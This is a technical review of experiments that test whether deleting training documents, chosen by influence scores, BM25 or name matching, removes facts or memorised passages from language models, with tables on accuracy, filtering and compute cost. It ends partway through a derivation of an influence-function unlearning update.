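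The standard error is 3 points for the proponents and 5 for BM25, so the difference between those two could be chance. These standard errors cover only the variation between training runs. With 50 facts, each is worth 2 points, and another 50 could give somewhat different results. The gap between 9 and 44 is too large for either kind of noise to explain.

### Why the facts survived

The pretrained model had answered all 50 questions wrongly. If the fine-tuned models got most of them right without any labelled statement, the answers must have come from another source.

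They might have come from statements that nobody labelled. TREx's labels are partly automatic and contain errors, and they mostly mark sentences that state a fact outright. Park and colleagues point out that a model can also combine facts. "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" together imply that the largest pyramid is in Egypt, though neither sentence counts as a proponent.

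BM25's list is a partial check on this, because an unlabelled restatement would usually share the names in the question and its answer. On average, the list contained about three quarters of a fact's proponents, and the rest were other examples that use similar words. Deleting it did more damage than deleting the proponents alone, as expected if some restatements were unlabelled, but the difference is within the noise. If the facts survived mainly because of plain restatements, deleting BM25's list should have done much more damage. Both lists would miss restatements that use a pronoun or another name, and pairs of facts like the ones about Giza.

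A model may learn a fact from a longer document even if no single sentence states it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that continued its pretraining on Persian text from which the researchers had removed certain facts. They suspect that the model also learns facts from documents that mention the two things a fact connects in different sentences, so they removed text more broadly. Deleting a similar amount of random text left accuracy almost unchanged, so the loss of text alone did not explain the effect. FTRACE-TREX examples are single sentences, which mostly prevents a model from learning facts across sentences, but a developer deleting text from ordinary web pages would have to account for this.

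The models may also have learned what kind of answer each relation takes. Park and colleagues give the example that a sentence saying a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian can help a model work out that a person from Korea is Korean. The benchmark's 31,479 questions have only 2,266 different answers, which leaves plenty of room for educated guesses. The last column of the table supports this explanation. The lists that did the most damage to the 50 facts contained few of their proponents, and they also damaged other facts of the same relations. Yu and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked examples include some that teach a relation's answer pattern.

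The model can learn from a pattern that the blank needs a musical instrument, but not that Kenneth Leighton played the piano. It could have learned that in pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues note that mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, and so included the articles that the benchmark's sentences come from. They warn that the right answer may have been "close to the surface" before fine-tuning, and they counted a fact as novel only if it was missing from the pretrained model's top three answers. The two deletion tests used a looser rule, which counted a fact as novel if the pretrained model's first answer was wrong. For some of the 50 facts, the right answer could have ranked second before fine-tuning and needed only a little training on the question format to rank first.

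Answer patterns and pretraining together explain the results better than missing labels do. The model would learn how to answer from fine-tuning on the remaining sentences, and it would already have learned many of the answers in pretraining. Deleting the sentences it learns a pattern from would then do more harm than deleting the sentences that state the facts. This is an inference from the results, since neither test separated the explanations experimentally.

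Akyürek and colleagues built a data set containing only invented things, such as "entity-3300", connected at random. The pretrained model answered none of its questions, and the fine-tuned model answered 81 percent. Neither pretraining nor educated guesses could fill in a deleted fact of this kind, so a model retrained without any statement of that fact should fail to answer questions about it. They used the data set to compare rankings and did not delete anything from it.

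### What else the model forgets

Yu and colleagues measured collateral forgetting on the 5,797 other novel facts that share relations with the 50 target facts. The loss on these was much smaller than on the targets in percentage points, but far larger in number of facts. After corrected EK-FAC's list was deleted, the models lost 22 target facts and a net of nearly 890 others. After the annotated proponents were deleted, they lost four or five target facts and about 60 others.

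On the remaining 2,590 novel facts, which belong to other relations, no deletion changed accuracy by more than 4 points. The damage therefore spreads mainly to facts of the same kind. A developer who wants a model to forget where one person was born could expect it to get worse at recalling other people's birthplaces too. How much worse is unclear, because Yu and colleagues only measured the damage from deleting the examples for all 50 facts together.

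None of this forgetting is an error under the formal definition of unlearning, because each of these models is the retrained reference model for the examples deleted from its data. But for a developer who starts with a fact to remove, the main difficulty is choosing which documents to delete, and collateral forgetting is a reason to prefer one list of documents over another.

### Other models and another way of tracing

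Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, also found in larger models that the method that ranked supporting examples best did not cause the most forgetting when its choices were deleted. They used 285 FTRACE-TREX facts in a training set of 6,708 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 placed 87 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS, a method that compares the directions of gradients, placed only 4 percent there. But after deletion and retraining, the model still stated 39 percent of the facts when BM25 chose the deleted examples and 29 percent when LESS did. LESS's deletions also caused more forgetting than BM25's in two models with about a billion parameters. The comparison has no control model retrained on all the examples, so it shows which method's deletions caused more forgetting but not how much of the loss came from retraining itself.

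They also planted falsehoods, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. For each of 20 answers, they changed half of the training examples to the same wrong answer, for instance from Italy to Canada. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the planted answer to 44 percent of the test questions, compared with 2 percent without the falsehoods. Next, they deleted the ten top-ranked examples of the roughly 60 for each planted answer and retested the questions on which the model had consistently repeated the falsehood. It still repeated the falsehood 27 percent of the time when BM25 ranked the examples and 1 percent of the time with Grad Sim, which also compares gradient directions. The rate was 33 percent with Grad-Dot, so gradient-based methods do not always beat BM25.

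The result is weaker evidence about single facts than it might seem. After training on data that placed the origin of a cheese in Canada, the model's output also placed the death of the Italian confectioner Pietro Ferrero there. The model had learned to substitute one country for another across different subjects. Removing that substitution is closer to removing an answer pattern than to removing a fact.

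Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trace documents in the opposite direction. They start from a text that the model has generated and train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. Then they measure the loss of both copies on every training passage and rank the passages by how much the two losses differ. They reason that if learning the text changes the model's predictions on a passage, learning the passage probably helped the model produce the text.

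The deletion test used a small GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on two million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Deleting the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages (0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 percent of the training set) and retraining raised the loss on the generated text more than deleting passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a search based on text embeddings. No earlier pretraining could interfere, but the test covered only four generated texts, all imitations of literary prose, so it did not directly test factual knowledge. The training passages also overlapped by half, so deleting one passage left its words in the neighbouring ones unless the method selected those too.

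Berdoz and colleagues ran a version of the tail-patch test on factual text, using a second model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One training step on the 20 passages their method ranked highest changed the probability of a generated sentence by 77 percent on average, compared with 68 percent for BM25's passages and 9 percent for random ones. With only the top passage, BM25 produced the larger change, 159 percent compared with 134 percent. These figures count both increases and decreases, and the method's ranking also ignores the direction of the change. This is a weakness for removal, because deleting a passage that made the sentence less likely could strengthen the knowledge the developer wants to weaken.

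### From fine-tuning to pretraining

In the FTRACE-TREX tests, every retrained model starts from the same pretrained parameters and follows the same recipe. With enough seeds and a control, researchers can attribute a difference in accuracy to the deleted examples, so the design is a sound way to compare lists of documents.

The drops do not carry over to pretraining, where deleting traced documents could have a larger or smaller effect. Deleting a Wikipedia sentence from the fine-tuning data does not undo the model's earlier training on the same article, so a fact that survived this test might disappear if a developer also deleted its statements from the pretraining data. But a web-scale corpus is likely to contain many more restatements than a collection of Wikipedia abstracts, and a traced list would miss more of them.

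Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in the form and timing of its examples. The fine-tuning examples are single sentences with a blank, much like the test questions, and the model is trained on each about five times at the end of its training. Much of what it learns from them may be how to answer questions in that format. A pretraining document is usually longer and looks nothing like the question, and the model may be trained on it long before training ends. To test whether deleting such documents removes a fact, an experimenter has to delete them from the pretraining data and repeat at least part of the pretraining.

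## Repeating part of pretraining without the matching documents

Repeating a short stretch of pretraining takes far less compute than repeating all of it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. They choose facts that the model learned soon after the checkpoint, search the next stretch of training data for documents that match those facts, and replace those documents with unrelated ones. Then they continue training from the checkpoint on the altered data and compare the result with a rerun on the original data.

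Everything else stays the same, including the order of the other documents and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For more than 96 percent of the removed documents, the replacement has exactly the same number of tokens, so the two runs process the same amount of text.

A fact counts as learned at a checkpoint if the model answers correctly there for the first time and keeps answering correctly at every later checkpoint in the test. In the original run, the model therefore got all the target facts wrong at the start of the stretch of pretraining and right at the end.

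### What a rerun requires, and why no two are alike

Most developers of open models release only the final weights. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) also released the training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). An experimenter repeating part of pretraining also needs to know which documents the model trained on at each step. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first model in the series, lists tools for reconstructing the order of the documents.

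Nadkarni and colleagues used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 (1B and 7B). They reran steps 2,000 to 2,150 and 3,000 to 3,150 of the 7B model's training. They wanted more closely spaced checkpoints for the 1B model, so they repeated its first 10,000 steps on the original data and saved one every 500 steps. They then reran steps 1,500 to 2,000 and 2,500 to 3,000 with altered data.

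Even with the same checkpoint and the same data in the same order, each repeated run gave different results. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to spreading the training over several GPUs. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. GPUs do not always add the same numbers in the same order, and training can amplify the tiny differences that result. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in this way produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model can get individual examples wrong that it used to get right. AI2 had the same problem when it repeated the start of its own 1B run. On the web page for the resulting checkpoints, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early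 training*, AI2 warns that their performance may differ slightly from the original's.

The noise is avoidable in small models. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that stayed identical to the last bit until the step where one row of the data differed. Nadkarni and colleagues instead repeated each run three or five times and averaged the results.

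### Facts that connect two entities

The main study used ParaRel, a collection of facts such as "Gabriel Axel is a citizen of Denmark" and "Picasa is a product of Google". The model passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any other candidate. This is easier than completing the sentence freely, so Nadkarni and colleagues compared accuracy with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation.

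They selected documents with two searches for exact names. The narrow search found documents that mention both entities of a target fact, and the broad search found those that mention either one. The table gives the share of the stretch that they replaced.

| Model and steps | Target facts | Documents replaced, narrow search | Documents replaced, broad search | Tokens replaced, broad search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
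| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

Replacing the documents that mention both entities lowered accuracy in every stretch but left it 30.7 to 66.5 points above the baseline. Replacing every document that mentions either entity completely suppressed learning in both models and all four stretches.

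In the reverse experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues took documents that mention both entities from the next stretch of pretraining and moved them earlier. The model learned many of the matching facts early, though not all. These documents evidently teach the facts, but other documents matter too.

In the fine-tuning tests, models seemed to rely partly on knowing what kind of answer a relation takes. Nadkarni and colleagues checked for this with replacement documents that state the same relation about other entities. Accuracy fell about as much as with unrelated replacements, so the drop came from losing the documents about the particular pair of entities rather than from losing examples of the relation.

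### The cost of a complete removal

Completely suppressing the facts required removing between 7 and 35 times as many documents as the narrow search found. Discarding between a quarter and a half of the training text to remove a few hundred facts would be impractical for any developer. Much of the excess is probably due to the answers often being countries, cities or large companies, which appear in many documents. For example, to remove the fact that one person is a citizen of Denmark, a developer would have to discard every page that mentions Denmark.

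Nadkarni and colleagues did not look for a smaller removal between these two extremes, but *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* offers some evidence that one exists. Its Persian experiment started from a model trained on English. Removing the sentences that contain both entities of any of 500 facts took out 0.6 percent of the Persian tokens and lowered accuracy in Persian from 46.6 to 40.0 percent. Removing every sentence that names a fact's subject, such as the person or the building, took out 8.5 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy to 32.4 percent. A model with no Persian training scored 26.0 percent on the same test.

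Some of the remaining accuracy could come from what the model had learned in English. On facts that the model got wrong in English, removing all mentions of the subject lowered Persian accuracy to 24.4 percent, close to the 24.1 percent of the model with no Persian training. So deleting everything about the subject may be enough when the model has no other source for the fact. But this meant deleting 14 times as much text as deleting only the sentences with both entities, even though the researchers had excluded very common subjects. It would also delete all the other information about the subject in those sentences.

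### Multiple-choice questions

Many questions can't be represented by a pair of names. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25 and the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). DPR uses neural networks to turn questions and documents into lists of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match texts that share few words. For each question, the researchers searched with the question and its correct answer together, then replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents.

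The questions came from SciQ and OpenBookQA, which cover school science, and from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The table shows accuracy on the questions the model learned during the stretch.

| Test and model | Questions | Unmodified rerun | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 160 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU, 7B | 77 | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
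| OpenBookQA, 1B | 47 | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 50 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ, 1B | 424 | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ, 7B | 353 | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Nadkarni and colleagues chose only questions that the original run had answered correctly. The unmodified reruns missed between 10 and 22 percent of them, so retraining alone again accounts for part of the drop in accuracy.

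Accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons, but never as far as the baseline. The drops ranged from 3.8 points, hardly more than the spread between repeated runs, to 41.5 points. BM25 always had a larger effect than DPR, but it also replaced 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens, because its documents were longer or overlapped less between questions. Part of its advantage may come from removing more text.

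Neither method was precise. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the top 20 documents for each target item, including the ParaRel facts. It judged that only 10 to 61 percent contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the data set and search method. For a question about what herpetologists study, for example, BM25 retrieved a page on the difference between amphibians and reptiles that did not give the answer. Human labels agreed only moderately with GPT-5's but showed the same general pattern.

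In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 changed the results very little. The missing sources were therefore probably either far below the cutoff in the search rankings or outside the repeated stretch of pretraining.

### Where the remaining knowledge came from

Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the surviving knowledge may have come from documents in earlier batches, chains of facts that link the two entities across documents, or documents about terms that the model represents in a similar way. They did not test these sources separately, but their results give some indication of how much each could explain.

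Earlier batches must have contributed to the right answers, because the model had already trained on 3 to 20 times as much text as each rerun covered, and the researchers did not change that text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes learning as gradual, with each batch that contains a fact raising its probability slightly and the increases adding up. As in the fine-tuning tests, some right answers may already have ranked close to first before the rerun began.

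Documents that mention only one of the two entities must have helped the model learn the facts. Earlier batches cannot be the whole explanation, because they were the same in every run and the model still failed to learn the facts when the stretch contained no mention of either entity. As in the fine-tuning tests, the helpful documents probably either restated a fact in a way the search missed or supplied one link in a chain of facts. For instance, a page that calls Gabriel Axel a Danish film director gives his nationality without containing the word "Denmark".

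Separate evidence suggests that related text can help a model as much as the text itself. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted thousands of documents, mostly scientific papers, into a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. The model got better at predicting similar papers it had never trained on, and this gain was larger than the extra gain from training on a given paper once. But they measured how well the model predicts text, not whether it recalls facts.

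Accuracy on the other ParaRel facts barely changed, which is evidence that replacing half of the tokens did not harm learning in general. It also suggests little collateral forgetting, but the average could hide losses among facts about the same people and places as the target facts. It covers roughly 9,000 facts, many of which the model had not learned and so could not lose. A drop of one percentage point would amount to about 90 facts, more than the whole target set in one of the four stretches.

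### From a short stretch to a finished model

The 7B model's reruns each covered about 0.6 billion of its 4.05 trillion training tokens, or 0.016 percent. They all came very early in training, and the first began after 0.2 percent of it, just as the learning rate reached its peak. This is a convenient time to measure an effect because the models were learning many simple facts, but they still had nearly all of their training ahead of them.

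If the model failed to learn a fact in one stretch of training, it could easily learn it in the next, because the later data still state it. The effect of the removed documents might also have faded even if they had stayed. Speck and Shepard inserted a short passage once, at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, the models that had trained on it predicted it better in all eight pairs of runs, but by the end of training the difference was no longer detectable. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect faded more slowly in OLMo 2 1B. The gain from a single exposure fell to 68 percent of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, and to 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000.

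Nadkarni and colleagues tested their models within 500 steps of every removed document, before much of this fading could happen. The drops they measured therefore probably overstate what removing the same documents would do to the finished model. Removing matching documents from all of pretraining could have a much larger effect, because the earlier and later statements of the facts would be gone too. Researchers can test that only by training from scratch on the filtered text.

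Longer reruns are possible with a moderate amount of compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a run that repeated the first 100,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training, with the same batches apart from planned changes and a faster decline in the learning rate at the end. The run covered 210 billion tokens, about 200 times as many as one of the 1B reruns by Nadkarni and colleagues, and took 15 days on a single machine with eight GPUs.

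The documents in these removals were all found by searching for names, words or similar meaning, so the results do not show whether influence scores would choose better documents. In the fine-tuning tests, the best gradient-based lists did more damage to the target facts than BM25's. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest using influence scores in their design. The amount of text should not prevent this, since Chang and colleagues searched 160 billion tokens with TrackStar and each of these stretches holds about one billion or fewer.

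## Pretraining from scratch without the targeted text

Rerunning only part of pretraining with altered data leaves relevant text in the data before and after that part. Pretraining a new model from scratch on a filtered corpus removes that text too. The method's weakness is that the filter removes only the text it detects.

### Deleting nearly a third of a web corpus

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They had noticed that models answer a question better when more of their training documents are relevant to it. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training corpus, and more than 55 percent of those that had 10,000.

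A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. In a manual check of 300 matching documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some relevant information.

The correlation alone does not prove that the documents cause the right answers, since questions about rare facts might be harder. (They are not harder for people, whose accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.) To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They grouped trivia questions by number of relevant documents, with each group covering a tenfold range, and drew 100 questions from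 each group. Then they deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest.

Deleting the targeted text removed about 30 percent of C4. The 100 questions with ten or fewer relevant documents account for at most 1,000 of the deleted documents, so common facts must account for nearly all of the deleted text.

The model pretrained without the relevant documents did much worse than the original model on questions that had many such documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the original model rarely answered those correctly anyway. So a model's accuracy on common facts depends on the documents that mention both entities, at least when a developer can find and delete all of them together.

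The second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Later reruns by Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this flaw by replacing documents instead of deleting them. Kandpal and colleagues try to allow for the shorter training by looking only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but it would lower accuracy on those questions too. The shorter training probably explains only a small part of the large drop. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment was also designed to establish a cause, and it doesn't show how much of the knowledge survived or why.

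A developer who replaces the removed documents with text from another source would have to filter that text too. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each question in five corpora, including C4 and Wikipedia, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora, so a fact that is common in one is nearly always common in the others.

### Deleting memorised passages

A passage of text is much easier to define than a fact, so a filter is more likely to remove every copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still reproduce a passage after its developers delete the passage from the training data and pretrain the model again from scratch.

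They first pretrained models with the GPT-2 architecture, in four sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model chose its most probable token at each step, so its output was deterministic. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced 151,598 sequences exactly.

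To delete these sequences, they moved a 50-token window across the whole corpus. The exact filter deleted a window only if all 50 tokens matched a memorised sequence. Stricter filters deleted a window if it shared any run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a memorised sequence. They then pretrained a new model on each filtered corpus and repeated the completion test. The table gives the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

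| Length of match that triggers deletion | Training tokens deleted | Memorised sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After exact filtering, the new model still completed about 60,000 of the deleted sequences word for word. Models of other sizes completed a similar share of the deleted sequences, from 40 to 48 percent.

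The ten-token filter seems to offer the best tradeoff. It prevented more than 97 percent of the completions and deleted less than 2 percent of the corpus. A five-token filter prevented another 1.5 percentage points of the completions but deleted nearly a third of the training text. The memorised sequences contain up to seven million different runs of five tokens, many of which must be ordinary phrases that appear across the web.

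### Why the passages survived

Liu and colleagues searched for text resembling six of the surviving sequences, two from each of the three weaker filters, and found near-copies of all six. The search was too resource-intensive to run on more. They also published random samples of surviving sequences for all four filters, which make the causes fairly easy to see.

Near-duplicates are the main reason sequences survive exact filtering. One surviving sequence introduces and then quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy and public trial. Another page in the corpus quotes the same sentence with "state" in lower case, and a third leaves out a few words and splits "wherein" in two. The exact filter misses both. It would even miss a perfect quotation with a different introduction, because the introduction is part of the 50 tokens it has to match.

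Other sequences survived because of short overlaps. One website opens its pages with a notice offering a selection of articles on some topic, and the topic's name recurs every few words. Notices on different topics, such as the history of the atomic nucleus and Sufi texts, therefore share only short runs of tokens, so even the 20-token filter leaves the other notices in place. The new model can learn the template from them and copy the topic from the prompt.

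The third cause is that some text is predictable enough for a model to complete without having trained on a copy of it. Given the first lines of the ten times table, the model correctly continued from 10 x 4 = 40. Other sequences that remained after the five-token filter run through the alphabet or list dates with their days of the week.

Liu and colleagues measured the shift towards predictable text in three ways. They gave the surviving sequences to the original GPT-2, which was trained on different data, and to a new model trained on a separate part of the same web corpus. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro which sequences merely continued a pattern. On all three measures, the sequences that survived stricter filters were more predictable.

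In a separate experiment, the researchers showed that someone can deliberately get around any choice of match length. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, they replaced half of the tokens at random, so that no version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the target text exactly. Splitting a text into 25-token chunks padded with random tokens mostly failed to make models reproduce it. Ordinary web text is rarely damaged in this way, but the experiment confirms that a model can put a passage together from many imperfect copies.

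### The same test on OLMo 2

*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the first 100,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with planned changes, including a similar deletion. The researchers sampled documents that the original model had trained on by step 90,000. From these they chose 1,000 sequences in which the checkpoint from that step, again prompted with 25 tokens, completed the next 25 word for word. They then found every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one of the 1,000 and replaced it with unused text from the same source. They also checked that the run's nine other experiments did not put any deleted sequence back.

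The new model still completed 74.4 percent of the sequences. The researchers compared this with the original model at other checkpoints, because a model can complete a sequence at one point in training and fail a few thousand steps later. The original model's score varied over training and was highest at the checkpoint used to choose the sequences. The new model would probably have failed on some of the 1,000 even without the deletion, so the deletion may account for less than the full drop of about 26 points.

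The choice of sequences probably helps explain why so many more survived than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Many memorised sequences in OLMo's data are standard notices, such as the licence header at the top of a code file. An exact-match filter that removes the header with "Copyright 2013" leaves the same header with "Copyright 2014". The new model also trained on about six times as much text as Liu and colleagues used, so its data could contain more near-copies.

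Each new model is the reference model for unlearning its deleted text, so an unlearned model could meet the formal definition of unlearning and still complete these passages. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on unlearning alone when a model must never produce a passage.

### Removing a text and removing a fact

A model can complete a passage without knowing anything about its subject. After exact filtering, one sequence the model could still complete was an advertisement from a family-history website. Given the opening words, the model continued with questions about where the English Ragsdale family came from and what its crest looks like. The advertisement doesn't answer these questions.

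A surviving list of US presidents is closer to factual knowledge. Given a prompt with George Washington and John Adams and their terms of office, the model continued with Thomas Jefferson, 1801 to 1809, and James Madison, 1809 to 1817, even though the five-token filter had removed every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with the list. The model presumably learned the dates from text that gives them in other words or another format, which a filter that matches wording is not designed to find.

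The passage-completion test is also stricter than the fact test, because a single wrong token among 25 counts as a failure, whereas a model can express a fact in any wording. A deletion can therefore greatly reduce passage completion without much effect on the model's recall of facts.

Another experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* gives a rough idea of how many different wordings a model may learn one piece of knowledge from. The researchers used a small language model to write up to 10,000 paraphrases of each of four invented texts. During pretraining, they adjusted how many paraphrases to insert so that the model gradually became more likely to answer questions about the texts correctly. This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text, and the final model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. A model may learn less from machine-written paraphrases than from natural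 documents, so fewer tokens might be enough. But an exact-match filter for any one paraphrase would have left thousands of others in the training data.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared models trained from scratch with and without the sentences that support particular facts. They trained GPT-2-style models on two corpora, a 5.6-billion-token sample of openly licensed text and a 4.8-billion-token copy of English Wikipedia. The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model gets a fact right only if it ranks the correct answer above all other candidates in three different sentence templates.

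The researchers considered only facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the corpus. For each of these facts that the first model had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentions both entities, including sentences that use an alternative name or a related word, such as "Polish" for Poland. They also deleted sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that entity has 30,000 or more mentions. Deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus.

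| Corpus | Facts with enough support | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Learned facts that the second model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

The small drops in accuracy understate the effect on the target facts. The first models answered roughly 113 and 660 of the supported facts correctly, and the second models missed 46 and 40 percent of these. The second models also got roughly 30 and 160 facts right that the first models had got wrong, which made up for much of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. For instance, removing most mentions of Warsaw can lead a model to correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

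Chance could explain part of the gains, and therefore part of the losses, because the researchers trained each model only once, with the documents in a different order for each, and did not train a second model on the full corpus for comparison. Either way, more than half of the facts survived the deletion of every sentence that the filter could match to both entities.

As in the fine-tuning tests, some of the survivors may be educated guesses, and others may come from sentences that the filter missed because they use a pronoun instead of a name. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a more drastic filter with a similar problem. The researchers replaced every name they could detect in a pretraining corpus with a placeholder, but they estimate from a check of 50 documents that their software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names, mostly rare ones. They also deliberately left pronouns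 in place so that the model would learn ordinary language.

### What influence scores would delete instead

Sindlinger and colleagues also calculated influence scores, which give some idea of what a traced deletion would look like. For facts that the first model knew and the second did not, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the right answers. For the Wikipedia model, they analysed the rankings from K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without its final scale adjustment. Only 19 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66 percent mentioned just one.

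As in the fine-tuning tests, a list based on these scores would contain few sentences that state the fact, which could be an advantage if the sentences with one entity help the model to answer. But 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as the place and date at the start of a news report, and deleting these might do little. The researchers think the fragments rank highly because their method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives each word in a short text more weight.

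To test whether a deletion guided by influence scores removes facts from a newly pretrained model, researchers would need to delete the top-ranked documents, pretrain from scratch and test the facts. Several studies come close, but none of them does all three. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model from scratch after such a deletion but did not test facts. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes retraining GPT-2 on a small set of Wikipedia text after removing the blocks with the highest influence scores, but it measures perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text in general. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts after full pretraining, but they chose the deleted sentences by name, not by influence score.

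### What the missing test would cost

Liu and colleagues report that their 1.6-billion-parameter model took eight days to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The OLMo 2 run in *Train Once, Answer All* took 120 GPU-days, also on H100s. The last two rows below are rough estimates based on these runs, since the compute for pretraining grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

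A convincing test needs more than one training run. One plausible design uses five versions of the corpus. One is the full text, and the other four have equal amounts of text deleted, each using a different selection method: influence scores, BM25, entity names or random choice. Training three models on each version, 15 in total, would measure the variation between runs.

| Model | Training tokens | GPU-days for one run | GPU-days for 15 runs |
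|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 1.6 billion parameters | 33.6 billion | 8 | 120 |
| OLMo 2 1B, shortened run | 210 billion | 120 | 1,800 |
| OLMo 2 1B, full length | 4 trillion | about 2,300 | about 34,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B, full length | 4.05 trillion | about 11,000 | about 160,000 |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 15 runs would cost about $9,000 for the smallest model and nearly $12 million for the largest. Scoring adds to this cost, since a method that needs the gradient of every training document uses about as much compute as one more pass through the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the compute for scoring by using a sample of five million sentences. They estimate that repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

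A university group could afford the smallest version of the test, and even smaller models would need less compute. All 32 models that Speck and Shepard trained from scratch used less than a fifth of the compute of one 1.6-billion-parameter run by Liu and colleagues. But a small model recalls few facts, which leaves little to remove. The Wikipedia model of Sindlinger and colleagues passed only 13.4 percent of the full benchmark.

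Researchers could also test many facts in the same run. If each model is trained without the documents for a random half of the facts, the other half can serve as a comparison. *Train Once, Answer All* supports the general approach. Its ten experiments together changed 1.8 percent of the training data, and accuracy on unrelated benchmark questions was 55.2 percent, compared with 55.5 percent without the experiments. But the facts would need to come from different relations to limit the collateral forgetting seen in the fine-tuning tests.

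Retraining is much less practical for answering removal requests. A developer might accept one full run to keep out a whole hazardous subject, which is the approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). But removing a single fact from a finished 7-billion-parameter model this way would take a new run of about 11,000 GPU-days, and the next request would require another.

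## Computing an unlearning update from attribution scores

A developer can also use influence functions to change the finished model directly. The step just before the influence score in the derivation estimates how removing documents would change every parameter, and the developer can apply that estimated change to the model.

### The update and a worked example

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training documents, $J(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. To remove a forget set $S_F$, take a small weight $\varepsilon$ away from each of its documents, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

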